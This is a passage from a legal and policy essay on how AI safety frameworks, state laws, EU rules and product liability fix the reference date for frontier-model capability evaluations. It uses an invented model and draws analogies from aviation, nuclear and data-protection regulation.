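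OpenAI has also moved away from a numeric trigger. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* instead requires tests with the "best presently-available scaffolds", or harnesses, which in effect means those available on the test date. It is the only current document in the table that commits a developer to watching for new elicitation techniques, though it leaves the response to OpenAI's judgment.

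A new model can trigger this process quickly. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. There is no comparable decision point when only a better method reveals that an old model is dangerous.

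OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that California can enforce, is weaker on this point. Under it, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, which commits the company to almost nothing. Its six-monthly decision has an exemption, like the EU Code's, for models whose capabilities have not materially changed. OpenAI also keeps the Code's general duty to act on reasonable grounds, but its examples omit improved evaluation methods, and it applies the duty only to models under the EU Act.

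In the same document, OpenAI makes a much more demanding commitment to keep the framework "state-of-the-art". California requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so this promise may bind OpenAI to the EU's standard under Californian law. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI breaches SB 53 if its framework falls behind the state of the art. OpenAI could respond by deleting the commitment, provided that it published the deletion and a justification.

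METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Google DeepMind. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In its February 2025 revision, it replaced both figures with an intention to test its most powerful models regularly.

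### Weakening a standard by amendment

Developers have loosened their commitments on releasing models and pausing development, as well as their testing intervals. Until April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It then said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, arguing that if one company paused alone, less careful rivals might set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises many people had relied on in making important decisions.

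SB 53 would not have prevented either change. Anthropic argued in 2025, accurately, that the law ensures developers cannot abandon their commitments "quietly", but they may still do so openly. The publication duty helps only if customers, journalists or legislators read the justification and hold the developer accountable for a bad one.

A developer also has 30 days after making a material change to publish it, so it could shorten its test plan on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and tell the public on 30 March. The more natural reading is that the change takes effect when the developer makes it, because there would otherwise be little need for a 30-day period. One could also argue that the old version stays binding until the developer publishes the new one, since the duty is to comply with a published framework. Anthropic promises to publish changes to its voluntary policy on or before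 the day they take effect, so the public should be able to see a change by the time it applies.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This rule applies beyond the framework, so Anthropic could breach it by falsely claiming to have completed a Risk Report on time, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. The exception for statements made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances" suggests judging a statement by what the developer knew when it made it. A truthful report of a score therefore does not become a violation because a better method later gives a higher one, but a developer might violate the rule if it learns of the better method and still repeats the old score as proof of safety.

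Penalties for breaking a framework give developers a reason to make vague promises. When Anthropic missed its testing interval by three days in 2024, it broke only its own policy. If a developer puts the same interval in a statutory framework today, a three-day delay could cost it up to $1 million, while a promise to test "from time to time" carries no such risk. New York's requirement for detail counters this incentive, and minimum standards would do so more strongly.

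Still, banning amendments would be worse, because developers would have to keep running tests that their own staff knew to be outdated. Neither state distinguishes between amendments that strengthen a framework and those that weaken it. It would be better to let developers adopt stronger methods at once but require them to publish any weaker rule perhaps 60 days before it takes effect.

### The invented model under its own framework

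This section assumes that the provider of the invented model is large enough for both laws. They may still not cover the attack of November 2027. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a cyber-attack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". If the attacker directed the model closely, the risk may fall outside the framework that the states enforce, but this section assumes that it falls inside.

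California's law applies to the December 2026 test. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the test but before the release, so the provider's transparency report must satisfy both laws. If the framework promises the best methods available at the time, the test that produced the 30% score meets that promise. The provider's obligations after the better method appears in May depend on what it wrote about retesting.

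| Rule in the provider's framework | What falls due after release | Effect of the May 2027 method |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months with current elicitation | Tests in April, July and October | The July test gives 55% |
| Report on all released models every six months | A report in July | The report should discuss it, but the provider may not have to rerun the test |
| Decide every six months, with no update if capabilities are unchanged | A decision in July | Probably none |
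| Test only new or substantially modified models | A test in September, if the new tools count as a substantial modification | The September test gives at least 55%, if the provider uses the method |

A provider with the three-month rule could still escape it. Suppose it reads the paper in May, fears the result and switches to yearly tests on 10 June. It would have to publish the change and a justification by 10 July, but it would no longer have to test in July. If it justified the change by calling quarterly tests a poor use of staff time and didn't mention the new method, the attorney general could call the justification misleading. That case would depend on emails and meeting notes from June and would be much harder to prove than a missed test.

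If the provider left the rule in place but skipped the tests in July and October, it would clearly be in breach. If each missed test counted as a separate violation, the provider could owe at most $4 million in New York and $2 million in California. A court hearing the case in 2030 would need the framework as it stood in each of those months. The provider must keep for five years the unredacted text of anything it redacted, but neither state's publication rules require it to keep old versions online.

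## How older technology laws fix the date

In California and New York, a developer largely sets its own reference date when it writes its safety framework. In aviation, nuclear power and data protection, where the same problem arose earlier, legislators and regulators chose the date. Their rules differ mainly in what happens when technical knowledge improves after a product or plant is in use.

The older rules mostly concern safety measures, such as a cockpit alarm or a reactor vent, while Article 55 of the AI Act concerns tests. Aviation rules also write much of the technical standard into the regulations themselves, so fixing the date of the law also fixes the date of the standard, but Article 55 refers to a standard outside the law.

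### Aircraft: the date of application

Before an airliner can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. Under section 21.17 of the aviation regulations (eCFR, *Designation of applicable regulations*), the applicant must meet the requirements "effective on the date of application". Rules the FAA adopts after that date, while engineers are still working on the aircraft, do not normally apply to it.

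The application date expires, which stops manufacturers from applying early to lock in old rules. An application for a transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners, lasts five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start. A manufacturer that runs out of time can apply again or extend its application by choosing a new date no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate. The date that fixes an airliner's rules is therefore usually no more than five years before its approval.

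A manufacturer may choose to meet a newer rule, but it must then also meet any other new rule that the FAA finds directly related. A similar condition would be useful for model evaluations. Without one, a provider might adopt METR's correction of its curve-fitting error, which lowered recent models' results, but ignore the longer tasks that METR added later.

Aircraft designs can stay in production for decades, and manufacturers modify them along the way. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) responded to a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. Under section 21.101, in the same eCFR edition, a manufacturer that wants to change an approved design must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules in force when it applies. The FAA explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013)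 that the aim is to assess the change and its effects without certifying the whole aircraft again.

The manufacturer may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. It may also use them for parts that the change doesn't affect, and where the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA also considers earlier changes, which makes it harder to avoid the newer rules by splitting a major redesign into small steps. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate, according to eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

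The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much these exceptions can allow. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as a change to the same type certificate. It accepted that full compliance with its 2010 rule on warnings to flight crews would be impractical, so the MAX kept an older warning system. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The main technical cause was new flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. It is uncertain whether a modern warning system would have prevented either crash. In 2020, Congress nevertheless set a deadline after which the FAA could no longer certify airliners without one. Two years later it lifted the deadline for the remaining MAX versions in return for other safety improvements.

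For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent of an application is the start of pre-training, when the provider commits to building the model. The provider of the invented model could then use the methods of March 2026 for its December test and ignore the better method of May 2027, as long as it did not change the model. A five-year limit would provide little protection because, with a new generation of methods every seven months, about eight would pass in that time.

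The new tools of September 2027 would probably count as a significant change. If the approval rested on the assumption that the model could not run code on other computers, and the tools let it do so, that assumption would no longer hold. The provider would have to test the tools, and everything they affected, with the methods of September 2027. The exception for unaffected areas would save the provider much less work than it saves an aircraft manufacturer, because the ability to run code or search the web could affect almost every risk the provider assesses, while a new engine has little effect on an aircraft's cabin doors.

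Aviation law also lets the FAA respond to dangers discovered in an unchanged design. The agency can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify aircraft already in service, and it grounded the MAX for 20 months. If nothing is unsafe but experience suggests an improvement, section 21.99 in the eCFR lets the manufacturer propose a design change. Once the FAA approves the change, the manufacturer must make the details available to all operators of the type. The date of application therefore protects a manufacturer from new demands on a sound design, but the FAA can still require changes if the design turns out to have been unsafe from the start.

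### German plants: a standard that moves with knowledge

German nuclear law takes nearly the opposite approach. Under section 7(2) of the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities may license a plant only if the applicant takes "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". This is the strictest standard on the German scale, and the Act does not specify what it requires.

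In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, a newer type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. A farm owner challenged the permit and questioned whether the Act dealt adequately with the dangers, according to Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I*. The German Constitutional Court upheld the Act in 1978. It reasoned that an open standard protects people better than a fixed one, because a rule that listed particular precautions would become outdated and might hold back safer technology.

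In a passage quoted in *Constitution and Laws*, from Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), the Court also said that the authorities may grant a licence only if they can practically rule out the harm by the current state of science and technology. If scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers can't yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence. Everyone has to accept the uncertainty that practical reason can't exclude.

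Large German reactors needed a series of partial permits, and the authorities could apply newer knowledge at each one. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the responsible minister in North Rhine-Westphalia ordered a reassessment of the Kalkar reactor's safety before its completion, as Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case* recounts. The reactor had met every licensing requirement until then, but its builders had worked for years without knowing what the next permit would require. The federal government disagreed with the state, and in 1990 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state had to follow federal instructions. The reactor never went into operation.

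A completed plant has more protection, because its licence remains valid until an authority acts. The Biblis A nuclear plant began operating under a 1975 authorisation. According to the *Kernkraftwerk Biblis A decision of the Federal Constitutional Court*, an incident in 1987 led to a safety assessment, which in 1991 found that additional safety measures were needed. The state of Hesse then issued an order to the operator, RWE, sixteen years after the authorisation. The plant later became the subject of another constitutional dispute, over whether the state or the federal government was in charge.

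The Federal Immission Control Act, which covers factories, conventional power stations and other sources of pollution, uses the middle step of the scale, the state of the art. Section 5 requires operators of licensed plants to take precautions that match the state of the art, and this duty continues after the licence is granted. Section 17 lets the authorities enforce the duty through later orders, which they should normally issue if a plant does not sufficiently protect the public. They must consider how dangerous the emissions are and how long the plant will remain in use, and they may not issue an order if the effort it requires would be out of proportion to the result. In that case, they can in some circumstances revoke the licence instead, which may entitle the operator to compensation.

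The federal government can also change the standard for a whole industry at once. In 1983 it used the Act to set new emission limits for large power stations, and it gave big existing coal plants until 1988 to fit equipment that removes sulphur from their exhaust gases. The limits and the deadline were in a published regulation, so changes to the standard were fairly predictable for operators.

The Kalkar test would be hard for the invented model to meet even before May 2027. Since the provider already had reason in December 2026 to doubt its 20-point margin, a regulator could reasonably find that the provider had not practically ruled out the danger.

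Under the German approach to existing plants, the next step in May would be up to a regulator, which would have to notice the new method, decide that the old test no longer gave enough protection, and order a new test by a given date. Proportionality would rarely prevent such an order, since a new test takes weeks. It would be harder to decide whether an order was proportionate if it required extensive new safeguards or the model's withdrawal.

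### Data protection: at the choice of means and during processing

Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. A controller must build data protection into its systems at "the time of the determination of the means for processing" and again at "the time of the processing itself". Each time, it must take into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risks to people.

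The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, explained the timing in guidelines finalised in 2020. The controller should consider its options while it is still choosing software, suppliers and procedures, because changes are harder to make later. Once processing begins, it must keep up with the state of the art, reassess the risks and regularly review whether its measures work, because a measure that was once adequate may become inadequate as technology advances. The controller may consider cost when choosing among effective measures, but cost doesn't excuse leaving people unprotected.

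The board applies the same duty to systems that companies installed before the GDPR took effect. Their design predates the law, but the controller must still bring them up to standard if they continue to process data. The "time of the processing itself" can therefore last for years, so Article 25 sets a standard for the design and another that continues to apply while the system is in use.

Berlin's privacy authority relied on this continuing duty when it fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million in 2019. The company kept tenants' data, such as salary statements, in an archive that could not delete data the company no longer needed. Inspectors found the problem in June 2017, and it was still there in March 2019. The authority fined the company only for the period from May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, and did not penalise the original choice of archive.

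Deutsche Wohnen contested the fine, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. Article 101 of the AI Act has the same requirement. The case is little help in deciding how quickly a company must adopt a new technique, because deleting old records was not new in 2018. But it shows that an authority can date a continuing breach separately from the decision that led to it.

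A model evaluation rule with this structure would apply when the provider plans its tests and for as long as it offers the model. In December 2026, the provider of the invented model would have to choose the best methods then available. In May 2027, without an order from a regulator, it would have to notice the new method, consider how much it might change the result, and run it if the risk justified the cost.

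The EU Code of Practice comes close to this rule, but it gives signatories a reasonable time to respond to improved methods, while Article 25 mentions no such period. The legislators who drafted Article 55 could have used Article 25's wording but did not, which is some evidence against reading the evaluation duty as continuous.

### US nuclear plants: later standards at a justified cost

American nuclear law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to justify any new demand it makes of a plant after licensing it. Section 50.109, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, calls such a demand a backfit and defines it as a change to a plant's design, equipment, procedures or organisation that results from a new rule, or from a new interpretation by NRC staff, after a specified date. For an operating plant, that is the date of the operating licence.

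The NRC must normally write a "systematic and documented analysis" before it imposes a backfit. Its staff consider the change in risk to the public and workers, the cost of installation and downtime, the age and type of the plant, and whether added complexity could make the plant less safe. The NRC may then require the change only if it would substantially increase protection and that increase justifies the cost for that plant.

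Neither condition applies if a plant needs the change to comply with its licence, existing rules or its own written commitments. They also do not apply if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety the law requires, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate. In those cases the NRC has to document its reasons, but it can consider cost only when choosing among ways to reach the required level. If the danger is urgent, it can act first and explain in writing later.

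The exceptions took nearly two decades to settle. The NRC adopted its first backfit rule in 1970 because nuclear technology was changing rapidly. Some critics complained that the rule let old plants avoid improvements, and others that it let NRC staff demand expensive changes with little safety value. The NRC added the cost test in 1985. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down that version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) because it allowed the NRC to consider cost when defining adequate protection. The court held that the NRC may consider cost only for improvements beyond that level. The NRC revised the rule, and the same court found the new version valid on its face in 1989, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

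After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the NRC used both parts of the rule for the same piece of equipment. Operators at Fukushima had struggled to open the vents that relieve pressure around a reactor, because the plant had lost power and radiation blocked access. A year later, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012) required American plants with similar designs to have vents that would work in such conditions. The NRC considered a similar accident unlikely in the United States and saw no imminent threat, but found reliable vents necessary for adequate protection. It gave the plants until the end of 2016 at the latest to comply.

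In June 2013 the NRC replaced this order with one that also required the vents to work after the reactor core had been damaged. According to the NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6*, the agency justified the basic vent on grounds of adequate protection, but the ability to work after core damage as a substantial improvement worth its cost.

In 2012, NRC staff recommended filters to remove radioactive material from the vented gas. The calculated costs exceeded the benefits, but the staff gave weight to factors that were hard to quantify. The NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015) reversed that recommendation. It put an individual's risk of a fatal cancer, even without filters, at less than a tenth of the level in the NRC's safety goal. Filters would have reduced contamination of land, but a severe accident was so improbable that the expected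 benefit was small. Most other countries were requiring filters for most of their plants, because they considered it enough that filters would help in an accident. In August 2015 the commissioners chose not to require filters or anything else beyond the 2013 order.

Model providers and regulators could learn more from another step the NRC took after Fukushima. On the day of the first vent order, it asked the operators of all American plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood risks using present-day methods. It did not treat this request as a backfit. According to the NRC's backfitting guidelines, requests for information fall under a separate provision, section 50.54(f), which requires the NRC to show only that the possible importance of the safety issue justifies the burden. The NRC could therefore find out what current methods revealed about an old plant before deciding whether to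 require changes.

A new model evaluation is much closer to this kind of recalculation than to a new vent. Even if a regulator had to justify the cost, it could often do so. Suppose a new test costs C, the harm it might prevent would cost H, and running the test and acting on the result would lower the probability of that harm by Δp. The test is worth its cost if

Δp × H > C.

If the test costs $1 million and the harm would cost $1 billion (the threshold in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk), reducing the probability of harm by more than 0.1 percentage points is enough to justify the test. The formula leaves out the cost of restricting the model after a bad result, which could far exceed the cost of the test. It also requires an estimate of Δp. The NRC could estimate the frequency of power failures and core damage from equipment data and earthquake studies, but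 nobody has comparable figures for misuse of frontier models.

The invented model's 50% danger threshold works much like adequate protection. If a regulator required the new test in May 2027 and the model scored 55%, the provider would have to bring the risk back to an acceptable level whatever the cost, though it could choose the cheapest safeguards that worked. If the new method raised the score from 2% to 12%, additional safeguards would have to pass both parts of the backfit test, and they would probably fail because they would improve safety only slightly.

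Rules that protect an approved plant can also discourage better analysis. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that an operator may need to amend its licence to use a better calculation method than the one described in its plant's safety report. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to allow some new methods without prior approval if the operator uses an approved process to check that they are reliable. A framework or standard that named one harness could likewise make it harder for a model provider to adopt a better one.

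### How the rules compare

The rules differ as much in who has to notice that knowledge has improved as in the date they use.

| Rule | Certainty for the developer | Safety when knowledge improves | Main cost | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | High, with a date known in advance | Little gain until the design changes, unless the FAA finds a danger | Meeting new rules when changing a design | The manufacturer, or the FAA in case of danger |
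| German plant law | Low before the licence, higher afterwards | Large gain if the authorities keep watch | Retrofits, within the limits of proportionality | The authorities |
| Article 25 GDPR | Low, because the standard moves without notice | Large gain if companies keep watch | Continual review | The company |
| US backfit rule | High, because the NRC must justify new demands | Gain only where it is substantial or necessary | Analysis by the NRC, then changes to the plant | The NRC |

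When rules rely on the regulator, companies know what they must do, because an order identifies the plant, the measure and the deadline. But these rules depend on a regulator that can keep up with new developments. At Biblis A, the order came four years after the incident. An AI regulator would have to follow research on elicitation, judge which methods matter, and work out which of the models on sale they affect. Providers can respond sooner because they know their own models much better and often develop new methods before anyone else. But if rules rely on providers, a provider may learn that the authorities disagree with its judgment only during an investigation, after harm has occurred.

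A rule for AI evaluations could combine the strengths of the GDPR and the backfit rule. Providers could have a continuing duty to look for better methods and to retest when those methods might matter. The regulator would have to justify any expensive change to a model that still scored below its danger threshold. This would make the party with the most information responsible for investigating, and protect providers from open-ended demands for safeguards that add little.

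The next table applies each rule to the invented model, treating its release as the equivalent of a licence where the rule needs one.

| Rule | Methods for the first evaluation | Effect of the better method of May 2027 | New tools in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | March 2026 | None, unless the regulator finds the model unsafe | Test with September's methods if the change is significant |
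| German plant law | January 2027 | The regulator can order a new test | Test with September's methods if the change needs approval |
| Article 25 GDPR | December 2026, then kept up to date | The provider must review its test and probably repeat it | Test with September's methods |
| US backfit rule | January 2027 | The regulator can require a new test if it justifies the burden | Outside the rule, which covers only changes the regulator demands |

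If the provider had ignored the May paper and never added the tools, only the GDPR approach would clearly put it in breach by November 2027. Under the German and American nuclear rules, it might not be in breach, because no regulator had acted.

### Where the analogy fails

Most of these rules protect people who have built something expensive in reliance on an official decision. An operator that has spent billions on a licensed reactor has a strong claim that the government should not change that decision without good reason. Neither the EU nor the two American states approve frontier models before release. The provider itself decides that its evaluation is good enough, so it has no official approval to rely on and a weaker case for fixing the methods at release.

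Repeating a test is also much cheaper than rebuilding a plant. Even the vents, a modest change by nuclear standards, had a deadline nearly five years after the first order. An evaluation takes weeks, and a provider can test a copy of the model while customers keep using it. A finding that retrofitting an old plant would be disproportionate is therefore little reason to think that retesting an old model would be. The two cases become more alike only after a bad result, when the provider may have to build new safeguards or lose revenue by restricting access.

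The NRC took almost three years to decide on filters, which was tolerable because filter technology changed slowly and the plants would run for decades. In that time, AI evaluation methods would go through four to five generations. A regulator that wrote a full cost-benefit analysis of each method would usually finish after researchers had replaced it. AI regulators would instead need standing criteria, such as how the gain from a new method compares with the provider's safety margin.

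Regulators can ground aircraft and shut down reactors, so a late discovery can still prevent further accidents. A provider that offers a model only through its own servers has similar control. If it has published the weights, anyone may hold a copy, including an attacker, and neither the provider nor a regulator can recall every copy. They could still use the results of a new test in May 2027 to warn possible victims and influence the next release.

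Before publishing a model's weights, a provider therefore has to leave a safety margin in its evaluation that will cover improvements in elicitation for as long as people might use the model to cause harm. The invented model's margin lasted only four months. If the provider keeps control of access instead, the margin needs to last only until it can retest and respond.

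## Liability for harm and the date of the developer's knowledge

People injured in an attack like the one in November 2027 may sue the provider for compensation. A court hearing their claim asks mainly what the provider, or anyone else, could have known about the danger, whereas a safety regulator would ask mainly whether the provider's test methods were good enough. A provider whose evaluation was state of the art may therefore still have to pay.

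In a product liability claim, the injured person must prove that a defective product caused the damage but, unlike in a negligence claim, does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

### The development risk defence

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, made manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. Under Article 7(e), a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product went into circulation. Lawyers call this the development risk defence.

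Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces the defence to the scandal over thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. In 1976 a draft directive made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting manufacturers from liability for such defects. The final directive included the exemption but let each member state remove it.

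The 1985 defence has a single reference date, so if it applied to the invented model, only knowledge available in January 2027 would count. The provider could read the May 2027 paper on the day it appeared, do nothing, and still rely on the defence in November, although it might be liable for negligence.

### Accessible knowledge

The United Kingdom's version of the defence referred to what a producer of similar products might be expected to discover. The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), partly because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had applied the wording wrongly.

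They also explain that a court applying the defence must consider the most advanced knowledge in existence, provided that it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The usual practice of the manufacturer's industry does not matter, and neither does what the manufacturer itself knew.

The judges left it to national courts to decide what "accessible" means. Their adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, had contrasted a discovery published in English in an international journal with one that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could hardly have known about the second. Translation software has weakened that excuse, as Izquierdo Grau notes. For AI, the more common obstacle is secrecy, since an elicitation method that a rival developer keeps to itself is not accessible. Methods in a public paper or code repository become accessible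 almost at once.

The defence is harder to satisfy than the evaluation duty in the EU Code of Practice, because the provider has to prove that nobody could have found the defect, whereas the Code requires it to use methods at the forefront of the field. Suppose the method of May 2027 only combined techniques that others had published by December 2026. A claimant could argue that the defect was discoverable at release, even though nobody had discovered it. The provider would reply that knowing to combine the techniques was itself knowledge that did not exist at release.

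The development risks defence is harder to use when the risk was already known. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to show which. The English High Court refused the defence because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, a provider that knows tests often miss abilities could not treat a missed ability as a development risk. The comparison is imperfect because the blood suppliers knew which danger they were failing to detect, while a model provider may know only that some ability could remain hidden. The defence should get weaker as published evidence about hidden abilities more closely matches the particular danger. If the harm came from a cyber ability, for example, large gains on cyber tests of similar models would weaken the defence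 more than large gains on puzzles.

### Control after release

The 1985 directive still governs products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs those released from that date on. As first published, it covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", which left products released on that day under neither directive. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this by changing the date to 8 December. The invented model, released in January 2027, falls under the 2024 directive.

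The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals extend this to software used through the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of non-professional data. If the November attack cut off a city's electricity, a patient injured in the blackout could claim under the directive, but the power company would have to rely on national law to recover its lost revenue.

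The most important change for the reference date is the concept of the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if, among other things, it can supply software updates, whether or not it does so. A provider that runs a model on its own servers therefore keeps control as long as it offers the model.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider when the product left the manufacturer's control, if that was after its release. The invented model has never left the provider's control, so a court would presumably consider the safety that people could expect in November 2027.

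Article 11 normally excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after release. This excuse does not apply if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, or to a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. If the tools added in September 2027 made the model defective, the provider could not escape liability by proving that the January version was safe. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary update and did not may be liable for the resulting harm.

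The development risk defence is still available for software, but it now covers a longer period. A manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of release "or during the period in which" the manufacturer kept control. The "or" can be read in two ways. If the manufacturer may choose the date, it will choose January, and the defence will work as it did in 1985. If the defect must have been undiscoverable throughout the period of control, the defence will fail because of the May paper.

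The second reading is better. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the longer period would have no effect if manufacturers could always rely on the release date. But the provider may still control the model in 2030, so a court applying this reading needs an end date and should use the date of the harm. If researchers had published the better method in February 2028, three months after the harm, it would make little sense to count it against the provider.

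Even with that limit, the rule is strict. If the method appeared a week before the attack, the defect would have been discoverable before the harm, and the defence would fail even though no provider could have finished a new test in time. The EU Code would give the provider a reasonable period to respond, but the directive has no such period because its purpose is to decide who bears the loss rather than who was at fault.

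### Better products and better tests

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, or an update, is already available or arrives later. If the provider releases a successor in October 2027 that refuses far more requests for help with cyber-attacks, that alone does not prove that the older model was defective. Without this rule, companies might hesitate to release improvements for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

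Unlike a better model, a better test reveals something about the product already on the market. Article 7(3) does not prevent a court from considering the 55% score, which describes the January model. It also would not prevent a claimant from using the successor as evidence that stronger safeguards were feasible, as long as there was other evidence of a defect.

The score alone doesn't determine whether the model is defective. The provider chose the 50% threshold, and a court could decide that the public was entitled to expect more safety than that, or less. It could also find the model safe enough, despite its ability to help an attacker, because its safeguards were strong. Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's actions do not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the provider could not shift the loss onto the attacker. But the court must first find a defect, and the recitals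 describe foreseeable use partly in terms of "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour. A provider could therefore argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose tool to be useless to criminals.

### Where member states can exclude the defence

Under the 1985 directive, Spain excluded the development risk defence for medicines and food, according to Izquierdo Grau, and France and Germany excluded it for blood products and pharmaceuticals. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products. Article 18 of the new directive lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

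A country can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of products, for reasons of public interest, and to the extent necessary. It must wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. "Frontier models" could be such a category. If a country excluded the defence for them, it would hold providers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered by any relevant date, while providers in a neighbouring country could still use the defence.

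Izquierdo Grau, who wrote about the draft directive, would go further and either abolish the defence for AI or have courts interpret it very restrictively. Izquierdo Grau argues that everyone knows AI systems can behave unpredictably, so unpredictable behaviour is a known risk that manufacturers accept. This is persuasive for a self-driving car that misjudges an unusual situation. But if knowing that AI is unpredictable were always enough to defeat the defence, it would never apply to AI, yet the legislators kept it in a directive they had expressly extended to AI systems. Most respondents to the Commission's consultation had also opposed removing it.

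### Negligence and the knowledge of the time

Negligence law differs from country to country. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have harmonised parts of it for AI. The best-known decisions on which date's knowledge counts come from English and American courts.

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found no negligence after a contaminated spinal anaesthetic paralysed two hospital patients in 1947. The hospital stored the anaesthetic in glass ampoules immersed in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too small to see. Storing ampoules this way was normal procedure, and nobody then knew of the danger, according to e-lawresources' *Roe v Minister of Health*. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident with "1954 spectacles", as the study site tutor2u records. Experiments suggest that such hindsight is harder to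 avoid than it sounds.

Denning added that a hospital could have been negligent if it had kept to the old procedure after 1951, when a textbook warned of the danger. The paper of May 2027 is the equivalent of that textbook in the invented case, so by that summer the provider needed a good reason for ignoring the paper.

A provider cannot rely on its competitors having done the same. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the forecast of worsening weather broadcast the evening before. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs' owner liable in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

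This rule avoids hindsight because it covers only what was "available" at the time. Radios were on sale in 1928, and the forecast was broadcast before the storm. Hand also gave weight to four other tows that had sheltered behind a breakwater that day, because their masters had decided to do so without knowing how the storm would turn out. A court could look for similar evidence about evaluations, such as other developers' retests of comparable models in the summer of 2027, before anyone had heard of the attack.

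The Code's "best practice" depends on what providers themselves accept, so *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that they can't rely on it as a safe harbour. If most providers left out an easily added setting that greatly raised scores, a court could find all of them careless. Following the Code would still be useful evidence of care.

### New Jersey's refusal and retreat

For a short time, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the date of knowledge did not matter. *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) concerned workers who had inhaled asbestos from the 1930s onwards. The manufacturers argued that when they sold the products, nobody could have known of the danger to such workers. The court assumed this was true but still rejected the defence, because the products had been unsafe without a warning, regardless of what anyone knew.

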